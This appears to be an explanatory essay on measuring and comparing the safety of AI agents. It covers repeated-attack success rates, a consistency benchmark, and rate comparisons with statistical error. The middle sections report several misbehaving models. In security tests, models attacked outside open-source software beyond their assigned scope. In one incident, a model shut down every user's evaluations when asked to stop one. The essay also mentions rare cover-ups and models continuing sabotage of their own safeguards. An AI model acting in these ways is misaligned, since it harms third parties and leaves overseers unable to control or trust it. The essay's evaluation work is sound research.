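Security testers often attack a system repeatedly and report how often at least one attempt succeeds. A VentureBeat article based partly on Anthropic's system card gives such figures for Claude Opus 4.5. The attack success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The article describes these as coding results, but it also gives 4.7% as the model's score on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, so the coding label may be wrong. Anthropic has since released several newer Opus models, so the figures are now useful mainly as a test of the formula.

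| Attempts | Reported success | Prediction if attempts are independent | Prediction if 37% of goals are out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

Assuming that attempts are independent predicts the results fairly well for ten attempts but badly for a hundred. One likely reason is that some attack goals are much harder to achieve than others. The last column shows a simple model of this, in which attackers never achieve 37% of the goals and have a 7.5% chance per attempt at each of the rest. They achieve the easy goals early, so later attempts are mostly at goals they can never achieve. The model closely fits the results, but there are only three of them and it has two adjustable numbers, so other explanations could also fit. Attackers who learn from their failures would have the opposite effect, because their later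 attempts would be more likely to succeed.

The formula can still hold when tasks differ in difficulty. If the organisation's tasks arrive at random from a fixed mix, the next task always has the same average chance of a violation, which the formula can use. The formula gives wrong results when an agent repeats the same tasks. Suppose B's 34% came from breaking a rule every time in 34% of the tasks and never in the others. An organisation that repeated a single task every day would then have either a violation every day or none at all, depending on the task.

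The expected number of violations over the whole set of tasks is the same whether or not the violations are independent. But clustered violations are easier to prevent. If most of B's violations come from one weekly script, the organisation can stop using B for that script.

### BARC-Bench and safety in five attempts out of five

A newer test, *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026), gave four agents 110 ordinary office tasks in simulated workplaces, with five attempts at each. The requests are legitimate, but carrying them out carelessly does harm. In one task, a manager asks the agent to book a meeting that will put an employee on a formal improvement plan. The company's calendar is visible to everyone, so the agent has to book the meeting without stating its purpose.

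The main measure is the share of tasks in which the agent commits no violation in any of the five attempts. Subtracting it from 100% gives the share of tasks with at least one violation. An agent can pass an attempt either by doing the work safely or by stopping to ask the user before doing anything unsafe.

| Model | Tasks with no violation in five attempts | Tasks with at least one violation | Violation rates per attempt that would fit |
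|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.7% | 27.3% | 5.5% to 27.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37.3% | 62.7% | 12.5% to 62.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.6% | 76.4% | 15.3% to 76.4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.1% | 90.9% | 18.2% to 90.9% |

The ranges in the last column are calculated from the number of tasks with at least one violation. GPT-6 Astra had 30 such tasks out of 110, and it attempted each task five times. If it committed a violation in only one attempt at each of the 30, its rate was 30 in 550 attempts, or 5.5%. If it did so in all five, its rate was 150 in 550, or 27.3%. The main measure therefore leaves the ordinary violation rate very uncertain. Li and colleagues warn that their measure is about consistency, not the likelihood of an unsafe action.

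They also report that Gemini was safe in at least one of the five attempts on 46.4% of tasks, and DeepSeek on 51.8%. DeepSeek is ahead of Gemini by this measure, although it is well behind on the main one. DeepSeek is often safe in some attempts at a task and unsafe in others, while Gemini tends to do the same thing each time.

Gemini's results contradict independence even more clearly than the Opus figures. Gemini was safe in all five attempts in 23.6% of tasks and unsafe in all five in 53.6%. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of a violation, the 23.6% would imply a chance of about 25%, and Gemini would have been unsafe in all five attempts in only about 0.1% of tasks. Most of its failures are therefore tied to particular tasks.

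B's score on a measure like this would also depend heavily on how its violations are distributed across tasks. If each attempt had an independent 34% chance of a violation, B would be safe in all five attempts on about 13% of tasks. If B always failed on the same tasks, it would be safe in all five attempts on 66% of tasks. Its violation rate and expected number of violations are the same in both cases.

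Requiring five safe attempts makes sense when an organisation will repeat a task and one mistake does lasting damage. Li and colleagues justify the measure this way, noting that a leaked resignation cannot be made secret again. The measure is too harsh for mistakes that are easy to correct, because one violation in five counts as much as five in five. The number of attempts is also a choice, and a score from five attempts is not comparable with a score from one.

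The researchers kept a hand-written task only if GPT-5.6 Sol acted unsafely in two out of three runs, and they applied a similar test to model-generated tasks, so the scores don't estimate how often ordinary office work goes wrong. Risk also depends on the type of task, so a company that uses GPT-6 Astra to tidy folders would face much less risk than one that uses it to write to staff. When the request itself was compatible with the rules, the agent was safe all five times in 96.4% of tasks involving file operations but only 65.6% of those involving communication.

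Errors by the judge accumulate too. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 90% of the runs they checked. If a judge wrongly flagged 3% of safe attempts, an agent that never broke a rule would pass only about 86% of tasks.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-6 Astra leads in BARC-Bench, but on 28 September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, announced that the model was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to attack targets outside the scope of its task. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes the test. The researchers gave the models difficult security challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet appeared to be available. The instructions listed the systems that the model was allowed to attack. The researchers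 recorded whether it instead attacked outside software, maintained by other people, to reach its target. Other language models simulated every system and person involved, so no real attack took place.

The most severe outcome was an attempt to place harmful code in the outside software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports such attempts in 29.2% of runs for GPT-6 Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers ran each of 100 scenarios five times, so these percentages correspond to roughly 146 and 31 attempts in about 500 runs per model. Because the runs repeat the same scenarios, they provide less information than 500 different scenarios would.

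OpenAI reports in its system card that the newer model, Astra, received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of internal coding tasks. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, gives the counts as 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol across 54,218 tasks.

| | AISI's security challenges | OpenAI's internal coding tasks |
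|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% of runs | 0.13 flags per 100 tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% of runs | 0.06 flags per 100 tasks |
| Astra's rate divided by Sol's | 4.6 | 0.47 |
| Astra's rate minus Sol's | +22.9 points | −0.07 points |

The odds ratio in AISI's test is about 6.1, and reading it as a ratio of rates would overstate the difference between the models. AISI did not compare the results with a fixed limit. Under the 1% limit used for A and B, Sol's rate would be about 6 times the limit and Astra's about 29 times.

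Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's on AISI's challenges and about half of Sol's on OpenAI's internal tasks. The differences between the rates are more informative than these ratios because an organisation can weight them by how often it expects each kind of task. If it counted a flag and an attack as equally bad, Astra would do more harm than Sol once more than about one task in 320 resembled AISI's challenges. Astra would be the better choice if almost all of the organisation's work resembled OpenAI's internal tasks.

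This calculation is rough. A complete attack on outside software is probably much worse than an average flag, which would make the break-even share smaller. But AISI switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such attacks. Souly and colleagues also found that Astra often reasoned about whether its surroundings were simulated, which they think may have caused some of the attacks. Some runs ended before the model had got past the early stages of an attack, so longer runs might have produced higher rates for both models.

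AISI later repeated the evaluation with eight models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra reached the most severe stage in 32% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, again a ratio of about 4.6. Anthropic's Mythos 5 reached it in 60% of runs, so Astra looks dangerous beside Sol but fairly restrained beside Mythos 5. GPT-5.5 did not reach that stage in any run, so the rise from GPT-5.5 to Sol has no finite ratio, but the difference is 7 percentage points.

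The follow-up does not cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI has tested that model's ability to break into a simulated company network. Breaking in was the assigned goal, so the result is weak evidence of how often the model attacks targets it was not given.

Souly and colleagues clarified the instructions for the ten scenarios that had most often led to out-of-scope behaviour in early testing, by adding that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Astra's complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, an absolute reduction of 44 percentage points and a relative reduction of 84%. The absolute reduction is larger than the gap between Astra and Sol over all the scenarios. Even so, an organisation that ran ten such challenges with the clearer instructions would have a better than even chance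 of at least one attack, if each challenge had an independent 8% chance of one.

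## Whether improvement between failing agents is meaningful

Clearer instructions cut GPT-6 Astra's attack rate from 52% to 8%, which is still above a 1% limit. A reader may count this as a real gain because fewer attacks do less harm, or may consider the model equally unusable at both rates. Which view is right depends on the decision the reader has to make.

### Why a lower rate counts for something

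The argument for counting the improvement is that expected harm equals exposure × violation rate × severity. If two agents do the same tasks and their violations are equally severe, the agent with the lower violation rate is expected to do less harm. The formula has no safety threshold, so this reduction counts whether or not the better agent is safe enough.

B can still do less harm than A if its exposure or severity is somewhat higher. Dividing the old violation rate by the new one shows how much exposure × severity can grow before it cancels the improvement. For A and B, this is 40 ÷ 34, or about 1.18. B would therefore do as much harm as A if the organisation increased the number of dangerous tasks it gave B by about 18%, or if B's average violation cost about $588 instead of $500. If an agent halves the violation rate, exposure × severity can double before the improvement is cancelled.

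The argument also assumes that someone has to choose among existing agents. A company's employees may already use A without permission, for example, and a ban may not stop them. Offering them B could then prevent more harm than waiting for an agent that passes.

Developers can't improve an agent without knowing which changes help. If a developer tries ten training methods and every resulting agent has a violation rate above 1%, all ten fail a pass-or-fail test with a 1% limit. The violation rates themselves may show that one method lowered the rate from 40% to 34% and is worth pursuing.

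### *The Enemy of Good*

The fullest version of this argument is in RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), where Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compare policies for putting automated cars on sale in the United States. One policy allows sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver, while the others wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer.

Kalra and Groves built a simple model, described in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, to estimate the deaths under each policy. The user chooses how quickly people adopt automated cars, how safe the cars are at first and later, and whether developers can upgrade cars already on the road. The user also chooses how much safer ordinary cars become and how automation changes the amount people travel. The model calculates yearly deaths with and without automated cars from these assumptions, but it does not predict which assumptions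 will come true.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) examines 500 scenarios and reports that introducing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives than waiting in most scenarios in the short term and in all of them in the long term.

| | Early introduction | Delayed introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10% better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
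| Years until automated cars drive 80% of miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The 10% advantage accounts for only a small part of the 1.1 million lives. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. At that rate, cars that stayed 10% safer than human drivers would save about 3,700 lives a year, or about 185,000 over 50 years, even if they replaced every human driver at once. Most of the rest comes from the assumption that the cars improve until they are about 90% safer in 2035.

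Kalra and Groves argue that early use would speed up this improvement, because developers learn from the miles their cars drive. Waiting might cause no extra deaths if cars could improve rapidly without widespread use, but the researchers consider that implausible.

Developers may be able to find an AI agent's failures without releasing it to the public, since they can run it through thousands of simulated jobs in a sandbox. But simulated jobs can miss problems that appear in real work. Anthropic spent 24 hours testing the alignment (how well a model's conduct fits what its developer and users intend) of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, before giving its staff full access. Anthropic reports that these tests missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged later in monitored use inside the company. This supports the view that developers learn from real use, but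 that use was internal, so the example doesn't show that developers need to release a failing agent to the public.

### Objections and evidence from the road

Kalra and Groves have reservations about the 10% rule. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes their warning that it may be too permissive given what society expects of machines, and that a middle ground may save the most lives. Kalra worries that one crash could provoke a backlash that stops the whole industry. The model has no separate input for backlash, although a user could represent it as slower adoption. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a robotics start-up, and says he had no influence on the report.

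Morrison, an injury researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, also raised concerns about public tolerance, telling HealthDay (2017) that statistics are not the only consideration. People may accept fewer deaths from a machine's errors than from human errors. A regulator could treat that attitude as a mistake or as a value to respect, but can't use the model to choose between them.

Koopman and Widen, a safety engineer and a law professor, raise a fairness problem by treating better average safety than human drivers as only one criterion, alongside avoiding negligent driving and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill 50 occupants and 40 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 10%, but pedestrian deaths would double. B could have the same problem if it broke fewer rules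 than A overall but leaked customers' data more often.

Safer cars could also lead to more driving. Leonard, Mindell and Stayton (2020) warn that people who no longer have to pay attention to the road might travel many more miles. If cars are only 10% safer per mile, an 11% increase in miles cancels the benefit. The RAND model allows for this effect, but its size is an assumption the user chooses.

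The 10% rule is also hard to apply, because someone has to establish that a car is 10% safer before it goes on sale. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that proving a car's reliability by test-driving would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. American drivers had about one death every 92 million miles in 2013, so a small test fleet could drive for years without any deaths and prove little. In a December 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Phil Koopman called this work dated and said researchers had since explored further limits on what such calculations can show about acceptable safety.

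Most of the current evidence comes from Waymo's driverless taxis. Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. Injuries are more common than deaths, so they allow a meaningful comparison sooner. The question was still in dispute in early 2026, when The Argument published *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* in reply to Bloomberg. A fair comparison has to match the roads, weather, traffic and kinds of driver, which *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes as surprisingly difficult.

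Waymo's record is evidence that automated cars can become safer than people, but even a clear advantage for Waymo would not prove Kalra and Groves right that releasing the cars when they were barely safer would have saved more lives. Waymo expanded city by city, and no company sold the public fully automated cars in 2020, so nobody has tried the policy in their early scenario.

### Why a lower rate may change nothing

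People who dismiss the difference between A and B are often thinking of a catastrophe. If a single violation can destroy the company, it matters little whether the agent commits 340 or 400 in a year. The strength of this argument depends on how many violations are catastrophic. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year, assuming each violation has the same independent chance of causing one.

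| Share of violations that are catastrophic | A (400 violations) | B (340 violations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 98% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 29% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.9% | 3.3% |

In the first two rows, switching to B barely reduces the risk. In the last row, it cuts the risk by about 15%, the same as the relative reduction in violations. The argument therefore fails when catastrophes are rare, although a company may still reject both agents because it considers a 3.3% chance of ruin too high.

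Small improvements are less valuable because attackers can try again. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, an attacker needs an average of 2.5 attempts against an agent that fails 40% of the time and 2.9 against one that fails 34% of the time. Even at 1%, a patient attacker needs only about 100 attempts on average.

The result is different if failed attempts carry a risk for the attacker. Suppose the organisation notices half of all failed attempts and permanently blocks the attacker the first time it notices one. The attacker then succeeds before being blocked in 57% of cases if each attempt has a 40% chance of success, 51% at 34% and 2% at 1%. A small improvement now helps a little, though reaching the limit helps much more. The earlier figures for Claude Opus 4.5 also suggest that some goals may stay out of reach however often the attacker tries.

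An organisation can also often do without an agent, and B's advantage over A is then irrelevant unless B beats that alternative too.

### When a better score leads to more use

The arguments so far assume a fixed workload, but people tend to give more work to an agent they trust. Suppose A's developer releases a successor, D, with a violation rate of 20%. Seeing that the rate has halved, the organisation's managers triple the agent's workload from 1,000 dangerous tasks a year to 3,000.

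| | Agent A | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous tasks a year | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Violation rate | 40% | 20% |
| Expected violations | 400 | 600 |
| Expected cost at $500 each | $200,000 | $300,000 |

Total harm rises by half, because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It rises further if the managers also give D more access. If they let D approve payments and the average violation then costs $1,000, the expected cost is $600,000 a year, three times A's.

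These figures cover only the harm the agent does. If employees used to do the 2,000 extra tasks and broke the rules in 5% of them, they committed 100 violations a year, so the organisation's total rises from 500 to 600, a smaller increase than the table suggests. If another agent as bad as A used to do the extra tasks, the total falls from 1,200 to 600. The same kind of substitution strengthens RAND's argument, since most of the miles that automated cars drive would replace miles that people drive anyway.

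The organisation can also prevent the increase by giving D no more than 2,000 dangerous tasks and no new access, because D will then do no more expected harm than A did. Harm grows because the managers decide to extend D's use, so they can't blame the lower violation rate. But they made that decision because of the lower rate, and a forecast that assumes constant use would miss the resulting increase in harm.

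### Claude Mythos Preview

In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned to date "by a significant margin" on essentially every dimension it could measure, but also said that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

Anthropic explains how both claims can be true by comparing the model to a mountaineering guide. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire seasoned guides for harder and more dangerous climbs, and the added danger can outweigh the guide's greater care.

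It gives three reasons why the same applies to more capable models. They can do more damage when they act wrongly, especially if they are as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. They often work in ways that ordinary users find hard to follow, so casual checks catch less. And because they work well alone, users have an incentive to give them more freedom and watch them less. In the formula for harm, the violation rate went down while severity and exposure went up.

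Anthropic's staff found Mythos Preview reliable and therefore used it widely, often with more access and less human involvement than they had given earlier models. They recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation that was no longer useful, and it shut down all similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful.

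Such behaviour was rare. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool, all from earlier versions. Unwanted behaviour involving deception fell by more than half compared with Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model. If all harmful behaviour had halved, total harm would still rise once exposure × severity more than doubled. A 50% increase in each would be enough, because 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

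That calculation is only an illustration, because Anthropic does not say how much more its staff used the model or how much worse its failures were. The system card supports the direction of the effect but not its size. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It separates the chance that a model attempts something harmful from the chance that the attempt succeeds. This distinction is useful because a more capable model can make fewer attempts but succeed in a larger share of them.

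The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* explains more briefly that more capable models can do more harm if they fail. It omits the effect of trust, which matters in practice because users can control how much they trust a model. Anthropic urged customers not to use Mythos Preview where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse.

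The claim that the model was the best-aligned also has exceptions. In external tests, researchers gave it conversations in which it seemed to have already started sabotaging its safeguards. It continued the sabotage more than twice as often as earlier models did. An average over many tests can improve while one dangerous behaviour gets worse.

The tension persists in later Claude models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview on alignment tests but better than most earlier Claude models, and that it still sometimes acted recklessly. In its September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

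### A, B or neither

The first case is a forced choice, in which a client's contract requires the organisation to use either A or B for its 1,000 dangerous tasks until the end of the year. The contract fixes the workload, so greater trust in B can't lead to more use. If the two agents' violations are equally dangerous, B's chance of catastrophe is lower than A's or practically equal. The decision depends on that assumption of equal severity, and B is the better choice unless its average violation costs more than about $588.

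Now suppose the organisation can also use neither agent. It then needs to know what the agents' work is worth. If an agent saves $2 on each of the organisation's 50,000 tasks, it saves $100,000 a year. A's violations cost $200,000 and B's cost $170,000, so the organisation would lose $100,000 with A and $70,000 with B. B is better than A, but the organisation should use neither.

With a saving of $3.60 per task, or $180,000 a year, A would leave the organisation $20,000 worse off and B would leave it $10,000 better off. The improvement now determines whether using an agent is better than using none. This holds only if the organisation is willing to weigh violations against savings. If it will not tolerate more than $5,000 of harm a year, as its 1% limit implies, it must reject B however much money B saves. The decision therefore depends on whether the organisation can do without an agent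 and whether its limit is negotiable.

For research progress, a lower violation rate is meaningful if it is a sign that the developer can eventually reach the limit. Exposure and the alternative to an agent don't matter here, because a test in a sandbox harms nobody. Suppose 60 of A's 80 violations happen because it runs scripts without reading them, and the other 20 come from attacks that nobody knows how to stop. Teaching A to read scripts could lower its rate from 40% to 10%. The early results would look excellent, but this method could never lower the rate below 10%, let alone to 1%. A developer who records the cause of each violation would know this in advance.

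A researcher can therefore treat the drop from 40% to 34% as a useful result while a buyer treats it as irrelevant. They disagree only if the researcher recommends using B, or if the buyer concludes that the research achieved nothing.

### How constrained reinforcement learning ranks agents that break the limit

Researchers in reinforcement learning have also had to choose between weighing safety against usefulness and setting a limit. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A designer can subtract a penalty from the reward for each unsafe act, much as the organisation subtracted the cost of violations from its savings. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead counts unsafe acts separately as "cost" and sets a limit on them. The aim of training is to

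maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d,

where d is the limit.

*Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) argues for a limit because a designer can't tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. The paper also argues that safety usually has a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further makes a system no safer in any useful sense.

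The Safety Gym test suite contains simulated robots that move to a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding dangerous areas, fragile vases and moving objects. Each step with an unsafe interaction adds 1 to the cost. In the experiments, an episode lasted 1,000 steps and the limit was an average cost of 25 per episode.

Ray and colleagues use two rules to compare agents:

- Every agent that breaks the limit ranks below every agent that keeps it.
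- Between two agents that keep the limit and have had the same amount of training, one is better if it has more reward or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other.

Neither rule ranks two agents that both break the limit. If every available agent breaks it, as A and B do, the first rule puts them all in the bottom group and the second never applies.

However, the published results include a measure that can rank these agents. Ray and colleagues report how far each algorithm's cost exceeds the limit, as a proportion of the excess for PPO, a standard algorithm trained without a limit. These are the averages over 18 environments, with PPO's reward also set to 1.

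| Algorithm | Trained with a limit? | Reward | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | No | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| CPO | Yes | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Yes | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Yes | 0.33 | 0.02 |

The two Lagrangian methods, which adjust the penalty for unsafe acts during training, come close to meeting the limit but collect only a quarter to a third of PPO's reward. CPO clearly exceeds the limit, so the first rule groups it with PPO and TRPO. But it exceeds the limit by about 41% less than PPO does, which a researcher trying to improve CPO would want to know.

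When two designs both break a limit, engineers who use evolutionary algorithms to search for designs often give the higher rank to the one that breaks it by less. This rule would put B above A without suggesting that either is acceptable. But the rule ignores reward, so an agent with a 33% violation rate that finished hardly any work would rank above B.

Ray and colleagues also measure how much unsafe behaviour occurs during training, because a robot that learns in the real world can do damage before it has learned to be safe. Their measure, the cost rate, is the total cost divided by the number of training steps. They prefer it because a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe things happened, and it allows comparisons between training runs of somewhat different lengths. They acknowledge that an agent whose cost swings wildly can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

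Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that average cost also does not show how long an agent stays in danger. In their example, an agent must get as close as possible to the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden zone, and each step in the zone adds a cost of 1. Two paths have similar total costs, but one agent stays in the zone for up to eight steps in a row and the other for at most three. Eckel and colleagues consider the longer stay more harmful and think it teaches the agent less about where the boundary lies.

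As an alternative, they divide the length of the longest run of unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length, then average the highest value from each batch of episodes. If both paths in the example lasted 50 steps, the scores would be 16% and 6%. Two agents that break a cost limit by the same amount can therefore rank differently. However, the length of a run is only a rough guide to harm, because a robot could smash a vase in one step or spend eight steps at the edge of a dangerous area without consequence.

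The violation rate for A and B omits the same information, since it counts a task with a violation once, no matter how many unsafe actions the agent takes. An agent that deletes one file and stops gets the same score as one that deletes 400.

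## Sampling error and small differences

The violation rates of 40% for A and 34% for B are estimates from 200 tasks, although the calculations so far have treated them as the true rates. Another 200 tasks of the same kind would probably have given somewhat different figures, so part or all of the 6-point difference could be luck.

### The margin of error for A and B

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance. For a violation rate p measured on n independent tasks, it is

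√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

The standard error is √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 200), or 3.5 percentage points, for A and 3.3 points for B. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 33% to 47% for A and from 27% to 41% for B. If testers repeated the test many times with new tasks and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

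To judge whether the agents differ, the organisation needs an interval for the difference itself, because the overlap between these two intervals does not settle the question. If A and B had attempted separate sets of 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.5² + 3.3²), or 4.8 points, and the 95% interval would run from about −3 to 15 points. B could be much safer than A, or slightly less safe. Since the interval includes zero, statisticians would call the difference "not significant" at the 5% level.

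These formulas are standard in other sciences, but people who test language models were slow to use them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) criticized the usual practice of printing the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be due to chance. It recommended reporting a standard error with every score. Meta had recently published intervals for many of its Llama 3 results, though Miller thought some were too narrow and others too wide.

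### Comparing the agents task by task

A and B attempted the same 200 tasks, so the organisation can compare them on each one. Suppose the results were as follows.

| | B breaks a rule | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A breaks a rule | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| A does not | 8 | 112 | 120 |
| Total | 68 | 132 | 200 |

In 172 tasks, both agents broke a rule or neither did. The whole difference comes from the other 28, where A did worse 20 times and B did worse 8 times. Scoring each task as 1 if only A broke a rule, −1 if only B did and 0 otherwise gives an average of 12 ÷ 200, which is the same 6 points as before. But the standard error is now

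√((28 ÷ 200 − 0.06²) ÷ 200) ≈ 2.6 points,

and the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 11 points. It no longer includes zero. A simpler check leads to the same conclusion: if a coin toss had decided which agent did worse in each of the 28 tasks, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would happen only 3.6% of the time.

Pairing helps here because some tasks are hard for both agents. With separate sets of tasks, one agent may get more of the hard ones by chance, which raises its rate regardless of how safe it is. A shared set prevents this. How much pairing helps depends on how often the agents fail on the same tasks. If their failures were unrelated, both would break a rule in about 27 tasks (40% × 34% × 200), and the paired interval would be as wide as the unpaired one. If they tended to fail on different tasks, the paired interval would be wider.

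Language models usually find the same questions hard, so comparing two models question by question, known as pairing, measures the difference between them more precisely. Miller calls this gain in precision "free" and recommends pairing wherever practicable. Outsiders can pair results only if the tester publishes the result for every task. With only the totals of 80 and 68, the overlap between the two sets of tasks could be anything from complete to very little.

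The paired result is fairly good evidence that B is safer than A on tasks like these, but it doesn't make B any more acceptable. The lower end of B's interval is 27%, which is 27 times the limit.

### How many tasks a comparison needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. If the true rates are 40% and 34%, an unpaired comparison with 200 tasks per agent will find a significant difference only about 24% of the time. To raise this to 80%, the usual target, the number of tasks per agent has to be

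n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.34 × 0.66) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 1,000.

With pairing and the same pattern of agreement as in the table above, about 300 shared tasks are enough. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a difference of 3 points takes roughly four times as many tasks as detecting one of 6.

Low power also makes statistically significant differences misleading. In the unpaired comparison with 200 tasks, a difference has to be at least 9.4 points for the interval to exclude zero. If the true difference is 6 points, every significant result in B's favour overstates it by more than half. Someone who reads only the significant improvements published from small tests will overestimate how fast agents are getting safer.

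Miller recommends working out the smallest detectable difference before running a test, since the test may not be worth running. In his example, a paired comparison on 198 questions can detect a difference of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. (He uses a slightly larger variance than his stated assumptions imply, and the corrected figures are about 12.9 and 6.8.) A test of that size can identify a clear leader, but it will usually miss an improvement like B's.

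### Leaders produced by chance

The risk of mistaking chance for a real difference grows with the number of agents compared. Suppose ten agents all have a true violation rate of 40%, and each attempts its own 200 tasks. The gap between the highest and lowest measured rates will average about 11 points. The lowest rate will average about 35%, and in nearly four out of ten such tests it will be 34% or lower. So B's result is roughly what the best of ten identical agents would get by chance.

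The spread is smaller when the agents are tested on the same tasks. If every pair of agents agreed as closely as A and B, the spread would average about 6 points, which is still enough to make differences between the agents look real in a table.

A developer who tries ten training methods on A and keeps the best-scoring agent has the same problem. Even if none of the methods works, one of the ten agents will probably appear several points safer than A. The developer can guard against this by testing the chosen agent again on new tasks and reporting only the second result.

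The winner should expect to do worse on that retest, because a leader's score usually contains some good luck that won't recur. If the agents' true rates follow a roughly normal distribution, the expected result is

average + (winner's score − average) × true variance ÷ (true variance + sampling variance),

where the true variance describes how much the agents really differ and the sampling variance is the square of the standard error. Suppose the average is 40%, the winner scored 34%, and the standard error is 3.5 points. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, only about 43% of the winner's lead is likely to be real, and its expected rate on a retest is about 37%. If they have a standard deviation of 10 points, most of the lead is real and the expected rate is just under 35%. If all ten agents are identical, the expected rate is 40%.

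#### Correcting for many comparisons

Ten agents can be compared in 45 pairs. Each unpaired test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of finding a difference between two identical agents, and over all 45 pairs the chance of at least one false finding is about 63%. (It isn't higher because the pairs share agents, so their results are related.)

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. Each pair must then meet a level of about 0.1%, and the difference needed for significance rises from about 10 points to 16. Holm's method gives the same overall protection but is a little less demanding. It applies the strictest level only to the pair with the strongest evidence and relaxes the level step by step for the others.

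The strength of the paired result for A and B depends on why someone compared them. If the organisation had planned to test only whether B was safer than A, the 3.6% figure needs no correction for multiple comparisons. If someone picked this pair after looking through 45 pairs, the result is far too weak to show that B is safer. Correcting for multiple comparisons also makes real differences easier to miss, so a buyer with a specific question does better to choose the comparison beforehand than to test every pair.

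#### Intervals for ranks

A ranking doesn't show how far apart the agents are, so first place looks the same whether the lead is half a point or 30 points. A tester can give each agent a range of ranks instead. If three of the ten agents are significantly worse than B after correction and none is significantly better, B's rank lies between 1 and 7. The bootstrap is another way to find a range. A computer draws 200 tasks from the test with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and ranks the agents on that sample. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of B's ranks form its interval.

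Rank intervals can be wide even with a lot of data. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) analysed nearly 30,000 runs by agents built on 54 models, using nine capability benchmarks. The models' rank intervals were still wide, and for many neighbouring models the odds of either being better were close to even. Adjusting for differences in testing conditions moved some models from one quarter of the ranking to another. The benchmarks tested whether agents can complete tasks, so the exact widths may not carry over to safety tests, but counting violations does not in itself make ranks more stable.

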